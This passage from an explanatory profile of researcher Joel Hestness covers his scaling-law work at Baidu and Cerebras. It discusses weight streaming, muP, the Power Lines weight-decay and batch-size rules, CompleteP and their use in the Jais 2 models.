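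Even that ratio depends on what a developer wants. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run after training. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues found in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (2026) that when the amount of data is fixed, the best model size keeps growing with compute. They trained on the same data repeatedly and used much stronger weight decay for larger models. Hestness's team had removed weight decay, which may have partly affected their estimates of the best model size.

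### Who gets the credit?

Schaeffer and colleagues credit Hestness's team, "and soon after" Kaplan's, with laying the foundation by showing that loss follows power laws in data, parameters and compute. That credit is fair to the two papers together, but the 2017 paper mainly contributed the finding about data. Kaplan's group added compute as a quantity to plan around, and Hoffmann's group later corrected their recommendations.

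There is a more public argument about whether Baidu discovered scaling laws before OpenAI. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a reworded copy of a news report, describes how the debate revived after Amodei, a coauthor of the OpenAI paper, talked about his time at Baidu on a podcast. He recalled noticing in late 2014 that speech models improved with more data, larger networks and longer training. The Deep Speech 2 results make his recollection believable, but he was describing a period about two years before Hestness completed his doctorate. If Baidu deserves credit for noticing the pattern early, some of that credit belongs to the speech researchers who were there before Hestness. The 2017 paper has the stronger claim to having measured the pattern broadly.

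## What has he worked on at Cerebras, and what has he said in public?

Hestness had joined Cerebras by April 2023, when he and six coauthors published *Cerebras-GPT*, a paper on a family of open language models. TWIML AI's online biography, *Joel Hestness*, calls him a principal research scientist and core machine learning team lead but gives no start date. An August 2026 report on Jais 2, a pair of Arabic language models, lists him among the core contributors without job titles, so his exact position in late 2026 is unclear.

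### Training on whole wafers

The third version of the wafer-scale engine, WSE-3, is a square of silicon about 21.5 centimeters on each side. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), it has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of memory on the chip.

That is a huge amount for a chip but too little to train a large language model. At two bytes each, the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model (its weights, in what follows) take up 140 GB. Training also needs room for the gradients, which show how to adjust each weight, and for the optimizer's own records. Cerebras keeps all of this in a separate unit, MemoryX, and sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time. *Jais 2* (2026) describes how this method, weight streaming, works on a cluster of machines:

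1. MemoryX sends out the weights of one layer, and a network, SwarmX, copies them to every machine.
2. Each machine applies the layer to its own share of the training examples, then moves on to the next layer.
3. After the last layer, the machines work backward through the model to calculate gradients, and SwarmX adds up the results from all of them.
4. MemoryX uses the totals to update the weights.

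Every machine in a Cerebras cluster does the same job on different data. On a GPU cluster, engineers often have to divide the model as well as the data, because memory is "tied to compute", as Lie (2023) put it in a Cerebras presentation. Hestness had faced the same problem when planning large models at Baidu. The Jais 2 team, which includes Cerebras, reports that 64 machines trained close to 64 times as fast as one.

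But using more machines requires a larger batch of examples at each step, and beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely speeds up learning. This may be why Hestness's group has studied batch size so closely. Cerebras also sells hardware for running finished models, including to OpenAI under a 2026 contract worth over $10 billion, but his papers there are mostly about training.

### Cerebras-GPT and μP

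*Cerebras-GPT* applied Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter and maximal update parameterization (μP), both from other groups. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues had developed μP so that researchers could tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. In a set of slides on training, Cerebras (2024) likewise recommended experimenting on small models, then using scaling laws to predict the result of the long training run. The slides' list of prior work on scaling laws starts with Hestness's 2017 paper.

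μP is needed because a good learning rate for a narrow network is too high for a wide one. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up inputs from the whole width of the layer before it. If the network becomes 28 times as wide and every weight still moves by the same amount, the sum can move 28 times as far. μP therefore divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by 28. It leaves the rate of the embedding layer alone, because that layer looks up values for one token and adds nothing across the width. μP also adjusts the size of the initial weights.

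The factor of 28 comes from Jais 2. Its engineers tuned a model with 100 million parameters and a width of 256, then carried the settings over to the 70-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 7,168. By the standard rule, their base learning rate of 0.0248 becomes about 0.0009 in the large model's hidden layers.

Later work suggests that μP works for a simpler reason than its theory implies. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from standard practice. With AdamW, a widely used optimizer, nearly all the benefit came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate. Making only that change to standard practice worked about as well as μP.

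### Power Lines: weight decay and batch size

μP covers changes in a model's width, but not changes in the amount of data or the batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models to work out rules for these. Hestness is the last of six authors, all at Cerebras.

They started with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In AdamW, a step looks like this:

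new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × update

Here η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Each step removes a fraction ηλ of the old value, so the effect of any one update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. A whole run has D/B steps, where D is the number of training tokens and B the number in each batch. Dividing the first number by the second gives the timescale:

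τ = B / (ηλD)

In a run of 100,000 steps, τ would be 0.1, which means that the final weights mostly reflect the last tenth of the updates. (This ignores the usual lowering of the learning rate during training.)

After experiments on images, Xi Wang and Laurence Aitchison had proposed in 2024 that the best τ stays constant. Bergsma and colleagues found that this holds, up to a limit, when only the batch size changes. For a model with 610 million parameters, the best τ was stable for batches of 63 to 2,016 text sequences, so an engineer who doubles the batch size should also double the weight decay.

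But the best τ falls as tokens per parameter rise, roughly as (D/N)^−0.5, where N is the number of parameters. If an engineer trains the same model on four times the data without changing B or η, keeping τ constant would mean cutting the weight decay to a quarter. Under the *Power Lines* rule, τ halves, so the weight decay only has to halve.

The rule predicted good settings for larger models that the team had left out of the fit, including one with 3.3 billion parameters. Tuning weight decay gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes, but the losses differed by only 0.005 or less except at the largest batches.

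The team then asked how much extra data a large batch costs. They used an existing formula:

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

D_min is the least data that can reach a chosen loss, and B_crit is the critical batch size. The table follows from the formula.

| Batch size | Data needed, compared with the minimum | Steps needed, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 1.25 times | 5 times |
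| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| Four times critical | 5 times | 1.25 times |

Quadrupling the batch size from its critical value takes 2.5 times as much data and reduces the number of steps by less than 40%.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the best batch size and the critical batch size both depend on the amount of data, D, regardless of model size. Earlier researchers had tied the best size to total compute and the critical size to the loss. The best size grows roughly as D^0.4 and the critical size as D^0.5. A small model trained on a lot of data can therefore make good use of many machines. With large batches, models of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter used less compute and time than models of 610 million parameters trained on 20.

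This advantage assumes that machines split only the data, as they do in weight streaming. The team calculated that if hardware could also divide the model perfectly, large models trained on less data would finish sooner, though they would use more compute. That result is closer to what Hestness and his Baidu colleagues had hoped for in 2018.

### Do these rules hold up?

The claim in *Power Lines* that the best batch size depends on the amount of training data, D, has held up better than the paper's exponent. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, built a scaling law in which model size has no effect on the best batch size, and it fitted another group's training runs well. But its best batch size grows as D^0.566, while the fitted exponent in *Power Lines* is 0.383.

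The difference matters little at moderate scale. For 100 billion tokens, both formulas give a batch of about 1 million tokens, if the sequences in *Power Lines* are 2,048 tokens long. But for 10 trillion tokens, they give about 6 million and 15 million. Schaipp's work also shows that such exponents can depend heavily on which data budgets are included. A direct fit to the same runs gave 0.584 with the largest budgets and 0.468 without them.

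Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) reject the batch-size law in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*. They trained a model with 164 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and a batch of 8 million tokens never did better than one of 0.5 million. This is weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because the *Power Lines* formula puts the best batch for 100 billion tokens near 1 million, much closer to 0.5 million than to 8 million, so the smaller batch should have done better under the law too. They object more fairly that Bergsma's team fitted the law to batches of less than about 2 million tokens, and that it may fail well beyond that size.

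Li and colleagues' results on weight decay support *Power Lines*. Their best learning rate hardly changed as data grew, and their best weight decay fell more slowly than the data increased. A rule from Apple conflicts with *Power Lines*. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) multiply both the learning rate and the weight decay by the square root of the ratio of batch size growth to data growth. For a model of fixed size, this keeps τ constant, as Wang and Aitchison had proposed. The results from Li's group favor the Cerebras rule, but they cover only one model size.

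More generally, a power law that fits over a limited range may not hold beyond it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* that the best learning rate for larger runs was higher than a power law fitted to smaller runs predicted. In one test, using the predicted rate would have required about 17% more compute. They kept the weight decay and batch size fixed, so they did not test *Power Lines* itself.

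### CompleteP: carrying settings to deeper models

μP's settings do not carry over well when a model grows by adding layers. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed CompleteP, a set of rules for changes in both width and depth. Hestness is the last of its nine authors, who include researchers at Princeton, Harvard and ETH Zurich.

A transformer passes a set of values, h, from layer to layer. Each block of the network reads these values, calculates a correction F(h) and adds it:

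new h = h + F(h) / L^α

L is the number of layers, which the team measured in practice relative to a two-layer base model. Without the division, a deeper network would add up more corrections. Earlier theory allowed any α from 0.5 to 1, and Greg Yang and colleagues had argued that 0.5 worked best. CompleteP uses 1, so doubling the number of layers halves each correction. It also includes rules for other settings, such as weight decay.

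The argument for α = 1 is about how each block learns. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights, and training changes both. Part of the effect comes from each change on its own, and part from the two changes combined. The ratio of the combined part to the first part scales as L^(α−1), where L is the number of layers. With α = 0.5, this ratio shrinks as the network gets deeper, and at 100 layers it is a tenth of what it would be with one layer. The block then learns almost as if it were a linear function of its weights, which the team calls lazy learning. With α = 1, the ratio is the same at every depth.

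Dey and colleagues tested networks of 2 to 128 layers. Only with α = 1 did the best learning rate stay about the same throughout. They then compared models of different shapes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. These are the results for the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding layers:

| Shape | Loss with μP | Loss with CompleteP | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
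| 32 layers, width 1,984 (the best shape) | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The 11.8% saving is more useful than the larger one, because the very deep model gained more from CompleteP but still had a higher loss than the 32-layer model with ordinary μP. The larger saving matters only to someone who needs a deep, narrow network for another reason, such as hardware. Narrow layers take up less memory when a machine loads them one at a time. The team makes this point about weight streaming in the paper, and ran all the experiments on Cerebras machines.

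The Apple researchers started from CompleteP but disagree about α. In their tests, settings carried over to deeper networks whether α was 0.5 or 1, and 0.5 gave a slightly lower loss for the largest model. Their extra normalization step makes training more stable, but removing it did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues had seen. So there seems to be a strong case for dividing by some power of the depth, but it is now doubtful that the power has to be 1.

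Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a mistake in the embedding layer's rule for ε, a small constant in AdamW. The Cerebras team has since corrected the rule and its published code, and thanks outside researchers for finding the errors. Apple's extended version also tunes separate settings for different parts of the network. In a run with about 600 times the compute of the 50-million-parameter model used for tuning, these settings made training 1.32 times as fast as shared settings did.

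### Jais 2: the methods in use

Cerebras used some of these ideas in Jais 2, a large model it built with Inception and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, both in the United Arab Emirates. Jais 2 has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training data contained about 2.2 trillion tokens, or roughly 32 for each parameter of the larger model, and 624 billion of them were in Arabic. In the team's own tests, Jais 2 had leading results among open models on two general Arabic benchmarks.

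Hestness is one of six people listed as core contributors for training and infrastructure. The team did nearly all the training on up to 64 Cerebras machines, though the last stage of reinforcement learning ran on NVIDIA GPUs.

His group's research influenced Jais 2 most clearly in the learning rate. The team used μP and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, as another 2025 paper by Bergsma, Hestness and colleagues had recommended. It is less clear whether the team followed the *Power Lines* rule, under which the weight decay should double when the batch size doubles. They doubled the batch for the 70-billion-parameter model during training, from 960 to 1,920, but the report gives a single weight decay of 0.1.

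CompleteP also played a smaller role than the report's citation suggests. The team kept the ratio of width to depth near an "empirically optimal value of 100," citing a 2025 paper by Dey and colleagues, apparently the one on CompleteP. The resulting ratios were about 105 (a width of 7,168 over 68 layers) and 104 (3,328 over 32). But Dey and colleagues attribute the figure of 100 to Kaplan's group, and the best ratios in their own tests were about 60 or lower. They found that the best ratio rises with model size, so 100 could be right for 70 billion parameters, but they tested nothing that large.

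The larger Jais 2 model also did not depend on transferring settings to a deeper model, because the small model used for tuning already had 68 layers, the same as the final one. Where the engineers did adjust for depth, they used its square root, which seems closer to α = 0.5 than to CompleteP.

### The 2024 interview and his public views

In May 2024, Hestness discussed WSE-3 on TWIML's podcast. According to the episode summary, he compared it with GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Inferentia chips, and talked about its uniform design, its memory and its support for PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks.

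He also described two lines of research meant to take advantage of the hardware. One was weight-sparse training, which sets many of a model's weights to zero so that a suitable chip can skip calculations involving them. The other was optimizers that use higher-order statistics, which probably means they use the loss's curvature as well as its slope. Neither is prominent in the later work. *Power Lines*, the CompleteP experiments and Jais 2 all used AdamW. Jais 2 produces many zeros in the values that pass through the network, but not in its weights.

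According to his TWIML biography, the 2017 work was the first to demonstrate predictable scaling laws for modern deep learning and started the trend of scaling studies. This goes further than the claims in the paper, and the earlier Deep Speech 2 results make "first" debatable.

The biography and the episode summary contain no views of his on the pace of AI progress, AI safety or AI governance.
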